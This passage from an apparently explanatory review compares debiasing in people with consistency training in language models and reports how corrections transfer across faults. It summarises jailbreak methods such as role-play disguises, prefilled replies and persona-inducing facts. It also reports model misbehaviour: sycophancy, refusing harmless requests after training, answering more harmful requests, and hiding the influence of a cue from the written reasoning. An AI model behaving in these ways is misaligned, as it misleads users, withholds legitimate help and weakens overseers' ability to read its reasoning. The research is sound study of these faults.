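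Training has also improved people's forecasts of world events. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a four-year series of tournaments, sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which some forecasters received less than an hour of debiasing training. Their accuracy was consistently 6% to 11% better than the control group's, as measured by the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. The result shows that a short lesson can help with questions whose answers nobody yet knows. However, these forecasters knew they would be scored, so it does not show that people remember such a lesson when nobody is checking.

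### Sixteen months after a course

*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) has the longest follow-up of the studies here, and it tested a much longer course. It compared 113 students in a semester of critical thinking with 284 in other philosophy classes at the same university. The course taught five rules, including the sunk cost rule, which is not to count money already spent as a reason to carry on, and the opportunity cost rule, which is to consider what the best alternative would bring.

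The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, so that students would commit to it in front of their classmates. For the rest of the semester, students met harder cases with the rules mixed together. When they broke a rule, the teacher reminded them of the easy case. Students also learned slogans, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses" for regression to the mean.

In the tests, students read some facts and a conclusion, then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly the facts supported it. By the end of the course, the trained group's average rating of a bad sunk-cost argument dropped from 5.4 to 1.4, while the control group's stayed at about 5.5. Sixteen months later, 94 of the 397 students answered new questions of the same kind, 28 of them from the critical thinking course. For those 94 students, the table shows how many points lower the trained group's average ratings were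 than the control group's. A larger gap is better for the five faulty arguments but not for the two reasonable ones, which Bishop and colleagues included to detect general scepticism.

| Argument to rate | Gap at end of course | Gap 16 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores opportunity costs | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Relies on sunk costs | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Infers a cause from a correlation | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Ignores regression to the mean | 2.8 | 1.1 |
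| Commits the gambler's fallacy | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Reasonable argument about a cause | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Reasonable argument for an action | −0.4 | 0.7 |

The gaps for sunk costs and opportunity costs are large and hard to explain without some lasting knowledge of the rules. The result for regression to the mean is less clear. After 16 months, its gap of 1.1 points was not much bigger than the gaps for the two reasonable arguments, so part of it may be general scepticism. With only 28 trained students, chance could also explain much of the difference between rows. Both groups rejected the gambler's fallacy (the belief that a run of luck must soon even out) from the start, so they had little room to improve.

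Students had chosen their own courses, and fewer than a quarter came back for the last test. Still, the two groups scored similarly on the first test, so a prior difference in ability is unlikely to explain gains this large. Months of practice with feedback may explain why the gains lasted so much longer than those from a short lesson, but Bishop and colleagues did not test which part of the course mattered.

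### The average effect, and what it leaves out

Results this large are unusual. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Its main estimate, which combines 160 results from 41 of those trials, is an average effect of g = 0.26 on the likelihood of committing a bias (95% interval 0.14 to 0.39).

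The statistic g is the difference between the average scores of the trained and untrained groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.26 puts the average trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained students. Under the same assumption, if half of the untrained students fell for a bias, about 40% of the trained ones would. At the two ends of the interval, that figure would be about 44% and 35%.

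The true average may be smaller. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in design or reporting could have distorted the result. They also found some risk of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. They conclude that education can reduce cognitive bias on the tasks it targets, but leave open whether it changes decisions outside the classroom. The average also doesn't show how quickly the gains fade.

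Studies disagree about which biases resist training. Swaryandini and colleagues name representativeness as one that seemed difficult to overcome. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an informal account of their project hosted by *Nature Human Behaviour*'s publisher, describes confirmation bias as almost impossible to shift through education and overconfidence as responding well to training with good feedback. But several games reviewed by Korteling and colleagues reduced both confirmation bias and representativeness for weeks, and Aczel and colleagues found no significant improvement in overconfidence. Whether a bias resists training probably depends on the lesson and the test as well as on the bias.

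The average is also very little evidence about biases that a course leaves out. Suppose a course teaches three biases and scores on each improve by 0.26. Each lesson may have raised the score for its own bias by 0.26 and had no effect on the other two, or it may have raised all three scores by a third of that amount. The test scores would be the same either way, but the score for a fourth, untaught bias would not improve in the first case and might improve as much as the others in the second. Combining dozens of trials can't distinguish these cases if each trial tested only the biases it taught.

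According to the informal account, teaching people about several biases together also worked better than teaching them about one at a time. This might mean people learn something general from the variety, but courses on several biases may also differ in length or method.

Testing a bias left out of the training would help to decide, but the result can mislead if the test resembles those for the trained biases. A student could score well on all five of Bishop and colleagues' faulty arguments just by giving low ratings. A student who learned that habit from four of the rules would appear to have learned the fifth without being taught it. The two reasonable arguments guard against this, and most tests of debiasing need something similar.

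Practice with a test can have the same effect. In one experiment that Korteling and colleagues review, people watched a video unrelated to biases, and eight weeks later they scored as less biased than right after watching it. The improvement was smaller than the one from the games, but researchers without such a comparison group would have credited it to the training.

### What to expect of a corrected model

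If language models responded to debiasing as people do, training against one fault would make it less common without eliminating it. The gain would carry over to new subject matter. It would be larger after long and varied practice, and smaller in real use than in tests that resembled the training. Research on people gives little reason to expect gains on unrelated faults, but too few studies have tested for such gains to rule them out.

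Debiasing may also work differently in models than in people. A person may know a rule but fail to think of it when it applies, as with the disappointing second visit to a restaurant. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so the correction need not depend on recalling a lesson at the right moment. The weights stay the same unless someone trains the model further, so the threats to retention are later training and unfamiliar prompts. But the model uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change meant to correct one fault could make others better or worse.

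Practice is also much easier to provide for a language model than for students. Bishop and colleagues needed a semester of teaching, whereas a developer can generate thousands of examples automatically and vary their subject and wording far more than any course could. But thousands of examples in a single format could also teach a model to recognise the format, much as a student might learn to give every argument a low rating.

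Testing is easier too. A developer can keep a copy of the model from before the correction and compare the two on identical questions, which removes the doubt about who signed up early for Sellier and colleagues' game. If each test starts a new conversation and the weights stay fixed, one test gives the model no practice for the next. The model also doesn't remember its training the way a student remembers a class, so a developer can test it without reminding it that it was trained. It may still recognise an artificial question as a test, so a developer would also need to check how it handles the kinds of requests real users make.

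## Fine-tuning on one bias and testing on others

Most research on transfer in language models builds on an experiment that Chua and colleagues published in March 2024. They trained GPT-3.5 to resist one biasing cue, a user's guess at the answer. They tested it on eight held-out biases because they wanted a method that would also work on biases nobody had anticipated.

### Building the training examples

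Chua and colleagues call their method bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). They made each training example in three steps:

1. They asked the model a multiple-choice question without any cue and saved the reasoning and answer it wrote.
2. They added a cue to the question, such as "I think the answer is (B)", with the letter chosen at random.
3. They fine-tuned the model to give the saved response to the question with the cue.

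For the oil spill question, for example, the model would see a prompt that favours B and learn to write its original argument for A. The method needs no answer key. If the saved answer was wrong, the model learns to keep giving it whatever the user suggests. The random letter sometimes matches the saved answer, so the model cannot succeed by rejecting every suggestion.

The researchers made 10,000 of these examples from collections of science questions and reasoning puzzles. Half of the saved responses included a chain of thought, and half gave only an answer. To vary the cue, they had GPT-4 write 64 paraphrases, added a version in which the user rejects an answer, and put the cue in different places in the prompt. They also mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions with GPT-3.5's own responses, so that the model would not get worse at following instructions.

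The self-training control used the same amount and mixture of text, but without the cues. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning eight times for both BCT and the control and averaged the results.

For most biases, the test used 600 questions from four other collections, which cover logic, academic subjects, common misconceptions and everyday events. A held-out result therefore reflects a change of task as well as a change of bias. The eight held-out biases were:

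- **Are you sure?** The model answers correctly, and the user questions the answer.
- **Post hoc.** The conversation contains a wrong answer that the model appears to have given already, and the user asks it to explain its reasoning.
- **Wrong few-shot.** The prompt begins with solved examples. One of them is the question the model is about to face, with a wrong answer attached.
- **Wrong argument.** The prompt includes reasoning in favour of a wrong option.
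- **Squares.** A black square marks the right answer in every solved example, but marks a wrong option in the final question.
- **Hindsight.** The model judges whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In the solved examples, the good bets all won and the bad ones all lost, but in the final question the outcome is misleading.
- **Distractor fact.** The prompt mentions something irrelevant about one option, such as where its first letter comes in the alphabet.
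- **Position.** The model picks the better of two texts, then sees them again in the opposite order.

The post hoc, wrong few-shot, wrong argument and distractor fact prompts include a warning that the cue might be wrong or irrelevant, so a model that follows the cue is clearly making a mistake.

### The biased reasoning rate

A model sometimes picks a given wrong option without any encouragement. Chua and colleagues therefore subtract the share of such cases. If *b* is a wrong option, the biased reasoning rate (BRR) is

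$$\text{BRR} = P(\text{model picks } b \mid \text{cue towards } b) - P(\text{model picks } b \mid \text{no cue})$$

With a wrong few-shot example in the prompt, the original GPT-3.5 picked the wrong option 48.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% without a cue. Its biased reasoning rate was therefore 35.5%, or about 36%. After BCT it picked that option 22.8% of the time, which gives a rate of 10.3%. The ratio of the two rates shows how much of the bias remains:

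$$\frac{22.8 - 12.5}{48.0 - 12.5} = \frac{10.3}{35.5} \approx 0.29$$

A ratio of 1 means training didn't change the bias, and 0 means training eliminated it. The "Are you sure?" and position biases don't push the model toward one particular wrong option, so the researchers measured them by counting how often the model changed its answer.

### How much carried over

The table gives the biased reasoning rate for each bias before training, after the control, and after BCT. The last column shows how much lower the rate was after BCT than after the control, as a percentage of the control's rate.

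| Bias | Before | Control | BCT | BCT ratio | Reduction beyond control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% | 0.14 | 81% |
| Wrong few-shot | 36% | 28% | 10% | 0.29 | 63% |
| Are you sure? | 50% | 39% | 17% | 0.34 | 56% |
| Squares | 52% | 34% | 21% | 0.41 | 38% |
| Distractor fact | 14% | 12% | 6% | 0.42 | 51% |
| Hindsight | 34% | 33% | 25% | 0.73 | 25% |
| Post hoc | 33% | 32% | 25% | 0.74 | 22% |
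| Wrong argument | 67% | 72% | 59% | 0.89 | 18% |
| Position | 51% | 48% | 49% | 0.95 | −1% |
| Average of the eight held-out biases | 43% | 38% | 27% | 0.63 | 29% |

Chua and colleagues put the average reduction on held-out biases at 37%, which compares the BCT model with the original. But the control also reduced the average, from 43% to 38%, without any training against bias. Compared with the control, BCT reduced it by

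$$\frac{38 - 27}{38} \approx 29\%$$

This is still a substantial gain, and BCT did better than the control on every held-out bias except position. Accuracy on questions without cues fell only slightly, from 62.9% for the original model to 61.5% for the BCT model and 61.1% for the control.

The researchers also read 971 of the models' chains of thought on academic questions, without knowing which model had written each one. They looked for coherent biased reasoning, which supports the wrong answer without contradicting itself. This is the hardest kind to catch, because a reader who doesn't know the answer may find it convincing. It made up 27.2% of the original model's responses, 21.9% of the control's and 15.1% of the BCT model's.

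### Changing the recipe

Varied wording was important. When Chua and colleagues used a single version of the cue, the held-out ratio rose from 0.63 to 0.80. The control's ratio was 0.88, so most of the transfer had disappeared. The number of examples mattered much less, as the ratio was still 0.66 with only 2,000 BCT examples in a training set of 100,000.

Training on bare answers, without chains of thought, also helped. When the researchers then tested the model with chains of thought, the held-out ratio was 0.70. But the hindsight ratio rose to about 1.11, so the model was slightly more prone to that bias than before training. The gain on hindsight in the main experiment therefore seems to depend on the details of the training method.

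### Did the model only learn to ignore suggestions?

GPT-3.5 may have learned only to ignore text that names an answer. That would be an identical element in Thorndike and Woodworth's sense, and the model should then show no gains on prompts without such text.

The failures fit this explanation. The position bias hardly changed, and swapping the order of two texts adds nothing to the prompt that the model could disregard. A wrong argument does favour an answer, but Chua and colleagues suspect it works differently from the other cues, by giving the model flawed reasoning to copy.

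In a further test, BCT did not make GPT-3.5 more consistent across rewordings of the same question, which fits the earlier results. GPT-4 rewrote each of 600 questions in ten ways that kept the same right answer. The researchers measured the entropy of the model's ten answers to each question, which is 0 bits if all ten agree and 1.16 bits if they split seven, two and one. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after either BCT or the control. GPT-4 averaged 0.76 bits, so GPT-3.5 had room to improve.

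The squares are the best evidence against this explanation. Those prompts don't state that the marked option is right, so the model has to pick up the pattern from the examples, yet the ratio still fell to 0.41. More than half of that drop also appeared in the control, but the rate after BCT was 38% lower than the control's. The distractor fact also fits the explanation poorly, because it mentions an option without recommending it.

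The post hoc result also fits the explanation poorly. Those prompts contain an explicit statement that a wrong option is the best answer, so a model that had learned to disregard such statements should have improved greatly, but BCT reduced the bias by only 22% beyond the control. Perhaps this is because the statement appears as the model's own earlier answer, whereas in training the suggestion came from the user.

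The "Are you sure?" test is weaker evidence of far transfer than it appears. The question names no answer, but the user says "I don't think that's right" before asking it, and the training data already included cues in which a user rejects an answer.

More broadly, the model may have learned to give less weight to anything in the prompt that favours one option without bearing on the question. This would explain the results for the squares and the distractor fact, and it would predict some harm where the model should follow the prompt. Chua and colleagues found such harm on tasks that require a model to go along with a user's mistake, such as copying out a passage that contains a small error. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, compared with 49.5% for the control. They suggest that the model had started to ignore instructions that merely seemed misleading.

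Even this broader lesson concerns only cues in the prompt, because the experiment did not test faults that involve no cue, such as inconsistent forecasts.

### Results on newer models

BCT has continued to work against the bias it targets. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that BCT made Google's Gemma and Gemini models less sycophantic. Activation consistency training (ACT), which matches a model's internal states with and without the cue, did the same. The evidence on transfer to other biases is less consistent.

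Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a modern reasoning model in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes a chain of thought by default, and Llama-3.1-8B, an older Meta model that they told to reason step by step. They trained both models to resist wrong arguments, the cue whose effect had barely weakened in GPT-3.5. The five held-out biases were suggested answers, distractor facts, post hoc, squares and wrong few-shot examples.

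BCT reduced the trained bias in both models. It also reduced the average across held-out biases in Llama, but not in GPT-OSS-20B, mainly because the post hoc bias became significantly worse in that model. Imran and colleagues point out that this was the only held-out bias to involve more than one turn of conversation.

BCT may still transfer in reasoning models despite this result. The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, and without a cue the original GPT-OSS-20B answered only 11% of them correctly. A model that is mostly guessing will often change its answer between two attempts, and the measure counts some of those changes as bias. The training questions were also much easier. Imran and colleagues think this difference in difficulty explains why their effects were smaller than those in GPT-3.5, but they did not test the idea.

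They also found that BCT made both models less likely to mention a cue, including a held-out one, when it still changed their answer. BCT penalizes any mention of a cue because it trains the model to reproduce a response written for a prompt without one.

To avoid this, Imran and colleagues developed rate-matching consistency training, which uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards some responses and penalizes others. It leaves the wording of the response free and adjusts only how often the model gives the suggested answer. Suppose that a model gives it in 40% of responses with the cue and 5% without. If *T* is 1 for a response that gives the suggested answer and 0 for any other, the reward is

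$$r = -(0.40 - 0.05)\,(T - 0.40)$$

A response that follows the cue therefore scores −0.21, and one that doesn't follow it scores +0.14. As the two rates approach each other, the rewards shrink towards zero. This method reduced the held-out average in both models, about as much as BCT did in Llama and more than BCT did in GPT-OSS-20B.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared BCT with ACT, rate matching and a method that works on the model's attention patterns. They used 1,213 questions to train Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B not to follow a suggested answer. All four methods weakened the trained cue's influence but had less effect on five held-out types of cue. In Llama, BCT had almost no effect on the held-out cues.

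Rate matching transferred best in both models, but in Gemma much of its advantage came from an unrelated tendency to answer D. After training, Gemma answered D to 54% of the questions without a cue, so it would often seem to resist cues that pointed to A, B or C. When Gupta and colleagues allowed for this, rate matching did about as well as BCT in Gemma but kept a clear lead in Llama.

BCT transferred in Llama-3.1-8B in one of these experiments but hardly at all in the other, so transfer evidently depends on more than the method and the model. Imran and his co-authors trained against wrong arguments and had the model reason before answering. Gupta's team trained against suggested answers, always put the cue in the same place, and asked for a single letter. The test questions and measures also differed, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

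### Ignoring a cue or judging it

Users' guesses are sometimes right, so an ideal correction would make a model resist only the wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues tested this by taking questions that the models got wrong without help and adding a cue to either the right answer or a different wrong answer. Before training, the models followed each kind of cue more than half the time. After training, they followed both kinds much less often, and the drop was about the same for each.

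This is to be expected from how BCT works. The training target is always the answer the model gave without the cue, even when the cue is right and that answer is wrong. In Gemma's training data, 239 cues pointed to the right answer, and the target disagreed with 144 of them. The easiest way to match the targets is to ignore all cues. Whether this is a defect depends on the situation. Someone using a model to check their own work would want it to ignore their guess, but a doctor who mentions a likely diagnosis may know something the model doesn't.

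The correction also depended on where the cue appeared. In training, Gupta and colleagues put every cue before the question. When they tested the same cues elsewhere in the prompt, most of the methods worked well if the cue came before the answer options and much less well if it came after them. With the cue at the very end, Llama followed wrong suggestions more often after BCT than before. This failure of near transfer, on the trained bias itself, resembles what happened to GPT-3.5 when the cue had only one wording. It suggests that a narrow set of examples teaches a model to handle a particular kind of prompt. The original BCT recipe varied the cue's position, which Gupta and colleagues found changes where in the prompt the correction works.

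### Rewarding independence from a cue

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, instead trained models on questions with known answers. They used reinforcement learning on small models from Qwen3, a family of Chinese open-weight models that can reason before answering. Each question had two options and a cue claiming that most people choose one of them, for example that 90% do. The claim was right exactly half the time, so it didn't help predict the answer. The model received a reward for answering correctly, a bonus for doing so despite a misleading cue, and a penalty for following a misleading cue.

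The even split mattered. When Wang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model only on misleading cues, it kept its original choice in 84.2% of cases with such cues, up from 63.6% before training. But when the majority was right, the rate fell from 90.4% to 71.2%. The model seems to have learned to oppose the majority, which still makes its answers depend on the majority's.

They then tested the model trained on the even split on three held-out biases, using questions from subjects it had not trained on. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates correct responses to prompts that contain the majority cue. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy when the bias worked against the right answer.

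| Bias | Original | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion (trained) | 70.1% | 83.3% | 80.5% |
| Expert's claim | 73.1% | 75.6% | 74.2% |
| Irrelevant information | 45.9% | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| Right answer listed second | 47.7% | 40.9% | 75.0% |

The gain on irrelevant information is very large but may not be reliable. The original model's four scores for this bias on the test questions match its scores on a separate validation set to within 0.001. Such a close match is very unlikely for two different sets of questions and may be a copying error. The validation set still shows a large gain, from 45.9% to 73.9%, but on two other collections of questions, accuracy under this bias rose by only 1.5 and 4 percentage points.

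Wang and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning teaches only surface patterns. In their smallest model, accuracy without any cue fell from 84.3% to 52.1% after fine-tuning. But in the larger model, fine-tuning transferred to experts' claims and irrelevant information nearly as well as reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning did not reduce the effect of option order. The original model was right 93.2% of the time when the correct answer came first and 47.7% when it came second. After training, it was right 90.4% and 40.9% of the time, a slightly wider gap. This matches the result for GPT-3.5, which Chua's team trained with a different method and a different cue. In both cases, the prompt contains no cue for the model to discount.

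After supervised fine-tuning, the reported accuracy was 75.0% in both orders. Wang and colleagues report exactly equal scores for the two orders in both models and on both sets of questions, so a mistake in the test or the table seems more likely than a complete fix.

### Lessons from psychology

Two other studies from 2026 draw on research into human bias. The first concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between pairs of responses and developers train a model to produce the kind that people prefer. A standard formula for the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

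$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_1 - r_2)}}$$

where r₁ and r₂ stand for how good the responses really are, and β for how reliably people choose the better one. If response 1 is better by 2 units, a person with β = 1 prefers it 88% of the time, but a person with β = 0.1 does so only 55% of the time. A choice made with a low β therefore reveals little about which response is better.

Developers usually give β the same value for every choice. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model estimate whether each choice reflected a cognitive bias, and lowered β when it probably did. They trained a model on a small set of questions covering eight biases, including anchoring, and labelled the biased answer as the preferred one in three quarters of the training comparisons. On 100 anchoring questions from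 a different dataset, the model answered 44.3% correctly, up from 37.7% before fine-tuning.

This is near transfer, because anchoring was one of the trained biases and only the questions were new. The gain is also modest. If each question offered two answers, as the description suggests, random guessing would have scored 50%.

In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to far transfer. They adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, turning each into a three-step procedure for a language model. One, called individuation, has the model focus on the person instead of the group, gather details about that person, and adjust its judgement. Another has the model imagine someone who defies the stereotype. The researchers delivered these procedures as examples in the prompt, through fine-tuning, and by having the model revise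 its first response.

To test for transfer, Raj and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples about gender alone and measured its bias on other social dimensions. All five techniques reduced bias on the untrained dimensions. The researchers give the largest reduction as 14.8% in one place and 14.8 percentage points in another, which could be very different amounts.

They measured these reductions against the original model, so some of the gain may come from fine-tuning of any kind. In their main experiments, fine-tuning alone produced only modest improvements, and most of the gain came from guided revision. A model revising its answer this way is following instructions it receives at the time, much as people do better on trick questions when told to reflect. The researchers also acknowledge that the model may only have become better at producing answers that score well on bias tests.

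The trained and untrained cases also involve the same error on different subjects, as with Fong and colleagues' lessons on the law of large numbers. A model that learns to recognise a stereotype about women and replace it with a judgement about the individual can follow the same steps for a stereotype about nationality.

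## Training against each fault in turn and testing on all

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 against one bias and tested it on eight others. Nearly all of those tests measure whether a model is too easily swayed, so a model that has become harder to sway should do better on most of them. Researchers also need tests for other kinds of faults to see what such a model does worse, and they need to train against those faults to see whether transfer runs in both directions.

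The full design uses several copies of one model. Researchers train each copy against a different fault and then test every copy on every fault. Suppose that $s_{ij}$ measures how badly the copy trained against fault *i* does on fault *j*, and $s_{0j}$ how badly the untrained model does on it. The improvement is

$$\Delta_{ij} = s_{0j} - s_{ij}$$

When *i* and *j* are the same, the value shows whether the training worked on the fault it targeted. When they differ, it shows transfer, and a value below zero is negative transfer, meaning that correcting fault *i* made fault *j* worse.

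### Two methods on two faults

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and their co-authors studied two faults that they consider alike. One was sycophancy, which they tested by having a user suggest a wrong answer. The other was susceptibility to jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request (as role-play, for example) so that the model answers instead of refusing. In both cases, the model responds well to the plain request but badly when someone adds text that should make no difference. The researchers trained separate copies of four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash against each fault, using both BCT and their own method, activation consistency training (ACT).

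BCT trains a model on responses, while ACT trains it on internal states. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a state, which is a long list of numbers. ACT adjusts the model so that its states on a prompt with a cue match the original model's states on the same prompt without it. The loss, which training tries to minimize, is

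$$\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}}) \right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the state of token *t* at layer *l* in the model being trained, and $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, which stay fixed. The double bars give the distance between the two states, and 𝔼 averages its square over all layers and over the tokens that both prompts end with. If the cue is an opening sentence such as "A math expert usually answers (B)", those tokens are the question that follows it. ACT uses no responses, so the model has no answer to imitate.

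Irpan and colleagues first checked whether matching states could work. They recorded the states of Gemma 2 2B, a small model, on prompts without a cue and copied them into the model as it processed the same prompts with the cue. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Copying the states at only one layer raised the rate to 65%. Training with ACT raised it to 64%, which is about two fifths of the gain from full copying. ACT may have gained less because it covered only the ending the prompts shared, while the copying covered every token in the prompt. ACT was limited to the ending because training on all the tokens had made the model's behaviour diverge.

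The table shows results for the two largest current-generation models in the study. The sycophancy figures come from different copies than the other figures.

| Model and test | Before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B: avoids a wrong suggestion | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B: answers disguised harmful requests | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B: answers harmless requests that look like jailbreaks | 97.1% | 100.0% | 89.4% |
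| Gemini 2.5 Flash: avoids a wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: answers disguised harmful requests | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: answers harmless requests that look like jailbreaks | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy, but BCT was much better against jailbreaks. It also had a worse side effect, as Gemini refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in this test after BCT. Refusing harmless requests is itself a fault, so this is a simple case of negative transfer. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would solve the problem, but they did not try it.

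They also did not report how the copies trained against sycophancy responded to jailbreaks, or how sycophantic the copies trained against jailbreaks were. If, as they suggest, the two faults are alike, training against either one should have reduced both.

### Three copies and four tests

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, report such cross-tests for Gemma 3 27B. They trained one copy against sycophancy, one against jailbreaks and one against "frustration", the distressed language that Gemma models tend to produce when a user keeps rejecting their answers. They tested all three on four faults:

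- **Sycophancy.** The score is the ratio of the biased reasoning rate after training to the rate before.
- **Harmful requests.** The score is the share that the model answers.
- **Frustration.** A user rejects the model's answers to a puzzle for 20 turns without giving a reason. Another model rates the distress in each reply from 0 to 10, and the score is the average.
- **Prefilled replies.** An attacker writes the opening of the model's own reply, so that it appears to have agreed to a harmful request already. The score is the resulting increase in compliance.

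Lower is better on all four.

| Trained against | Sycophancy | Harmful requests | Frustration | Prefilled replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Taken at face value, the table shows that training against one fault sometimes greatly reduced another and sometimes made another much worse. Training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy, although none of the training prompts involved sycophancy. Training for calm replies nearly eliminated frustration but raised compliance with harmful requests from 49% to 87%. Training against sycophancy increased frustration.

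Gautam and colleagues infer that training against one fault reduces another when both need the same correction, and worsens it when they need opposite ones. On their account, correcting either sycophancy or vulnerability to jailbreaks requires teaching a model to resist misleading context. Correcting frustration requires teaching it to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

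However, several of these numbers are doubtful, most importantly the 0.87. The main text treats it as the share of harmful requests that the copy answered, but an appendix gives the same two figures, 0.49 and 0.87, as the share refused. If the appendix is right, training for calm made the model much safer. The untrained model's score fits both readings, because a model that answers about half of the requests also refuses about half. The introduction and appendix discuss the results as refusals, but a separate table of jailbreak results gives 0.49 as the untrained model's rate of compliance. Until someone resolves this, the 0.87 is not good evidence of harm.

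The sycophancy column has a similar problem. In the results for individual models, training against sycophancy lowered Gemma 3 27B's biased reasoning rate from 0.267 to 0.039, a ratio of about 0.15. The 0.04 in the table looks like the rate instead. If the 0.42 for the copy trained against jailbreaks is also a rate, then that copy became more sycophantic than the untrained model rather than less.

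The gains on prefilled replies are uncertain too. On another set of prompts, the untrained Gemma scored 0.36 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.52. If the 0.52 in the table is actually Llama's score, this column shows almost no transfer.

Oddly, training against jailbreaks also changed sycophancy and frustration but not its own target, which went from 0.49 to 0.51. With the same method and model, Irpan and colleagues had cut compliance from 76.4% to 11.0%. The difference may arise because Irpan's team tested with disguised harmful requests, whereas Gautam and colleagues seem to have used plain ones. BCT trains a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one, so it should leave responses to plain requests about the same. The copy may have improved on disguised requests without the test showing it.

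The frustration column is the most reliable of the four, but the rise to 5.91 after sycophancy training probably reflects the training method more than the fault being corrected. Gautam and colleagues used BCT for the jailbreak and frustration copies, but for the sycophancy copy they used MLP consistency training (MLPCT), a relative of ACT that matches states partway through each layer. When they used MLPCT to train directly against frustration, the score also rose, from 4.50 to 5.87. The rise to 5.91 therefore doesn't show that correcting sycophancy worsens frustration. Training a copy against sycophancy with BCT would have been a better test.

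The remaining result is that training against jailbreaks lowered frustration from 4.50 to 0.81. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions lowered it only to 3.20, so fine-tuning alone probably doesn't explain the drop. This may be the study's best evidence that correcting one fault can reduce a very different one, but it comes from one trained copy of one model.

### Testing the rule about opposite corrections

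The drop in frustration is hard to reconcile with the rule. If calm engagement and refusal are opposite corrections, training a model to refuse disguised requests should have made frustration worse. The rule could still be right if the two corrections are not opposites, but then it predicts little until someone specifies, before seeing the results, which faults need which correction.

Another difficulty is that training for calm had mixed effects on safety. Gautam and colleagues gave the copy trained for calm biographical facts about five notorious people, one at a time. Such facts can lead a model to answer as if it were that person. They scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer answers. When the facts came before the question, the copy averaged 62.5, compared with 52.6 for the untrained model. When the same facts came after the question, it averaged 48.0, compared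 with 77.8 for the untrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for perhaps a third of that drop, since the copy trained on instructions scored 67.8.

In both versions the model should not take on the persona, yet the training helped in one and did harm in the other. The researchers suggest that facts placed after the question work like an instruction to play a role, and that the copy had learned to cooperate with whatever the user asks. That seems plausible, and it fits another result, in which the same copy became 14.4 percentage points more susceptible to wrong arguments. If so, the effect depended on what the training had taught the model to do, which could not be inferred solely from the fault it was meant to fix.

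*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a larger grid of tests, but the researchers put faults into models instead of removing them. They fine-tuned copies of three models, each on harmful examples from one of 12 combinations of subject (medicine, sports or finance) and type of task, such as giving advice or writing a summary. They then tested each copy on all 12. The harmful behaviour spread most strongly to the same type of task in other subjects. If corrections spread in the same way, the type of task in the training examples should matter more than their subject.

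### Keeping a right answer and changing a wrong one

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of opposite corrections. A model should keep a correct answer when a user merely objects, and change a wrong answer when it receives good evidence. Ma's team measured the first by having a user suggest a wrong answer to questions the model had answered correctly and ask "Are you sure?" They measured the second by supplying a reference note, such as the opening of an encyclopedia article, for questions the model had answered wrongly.

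The researchers used all 16 combinations of four small open-weight models and four sets of questions. For each combination, they trained one copy of the model to resist pressure, one to update on evidence and one to do both. Training to resist pressure succeeded in 12 combinations, but the researchers counted some loss of updating in nine of those. The worst case was Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset, which gave in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often but corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often when given a reference note. Training to update succeeded in 13 combinations and weakened resistance to pressure in seven of them.

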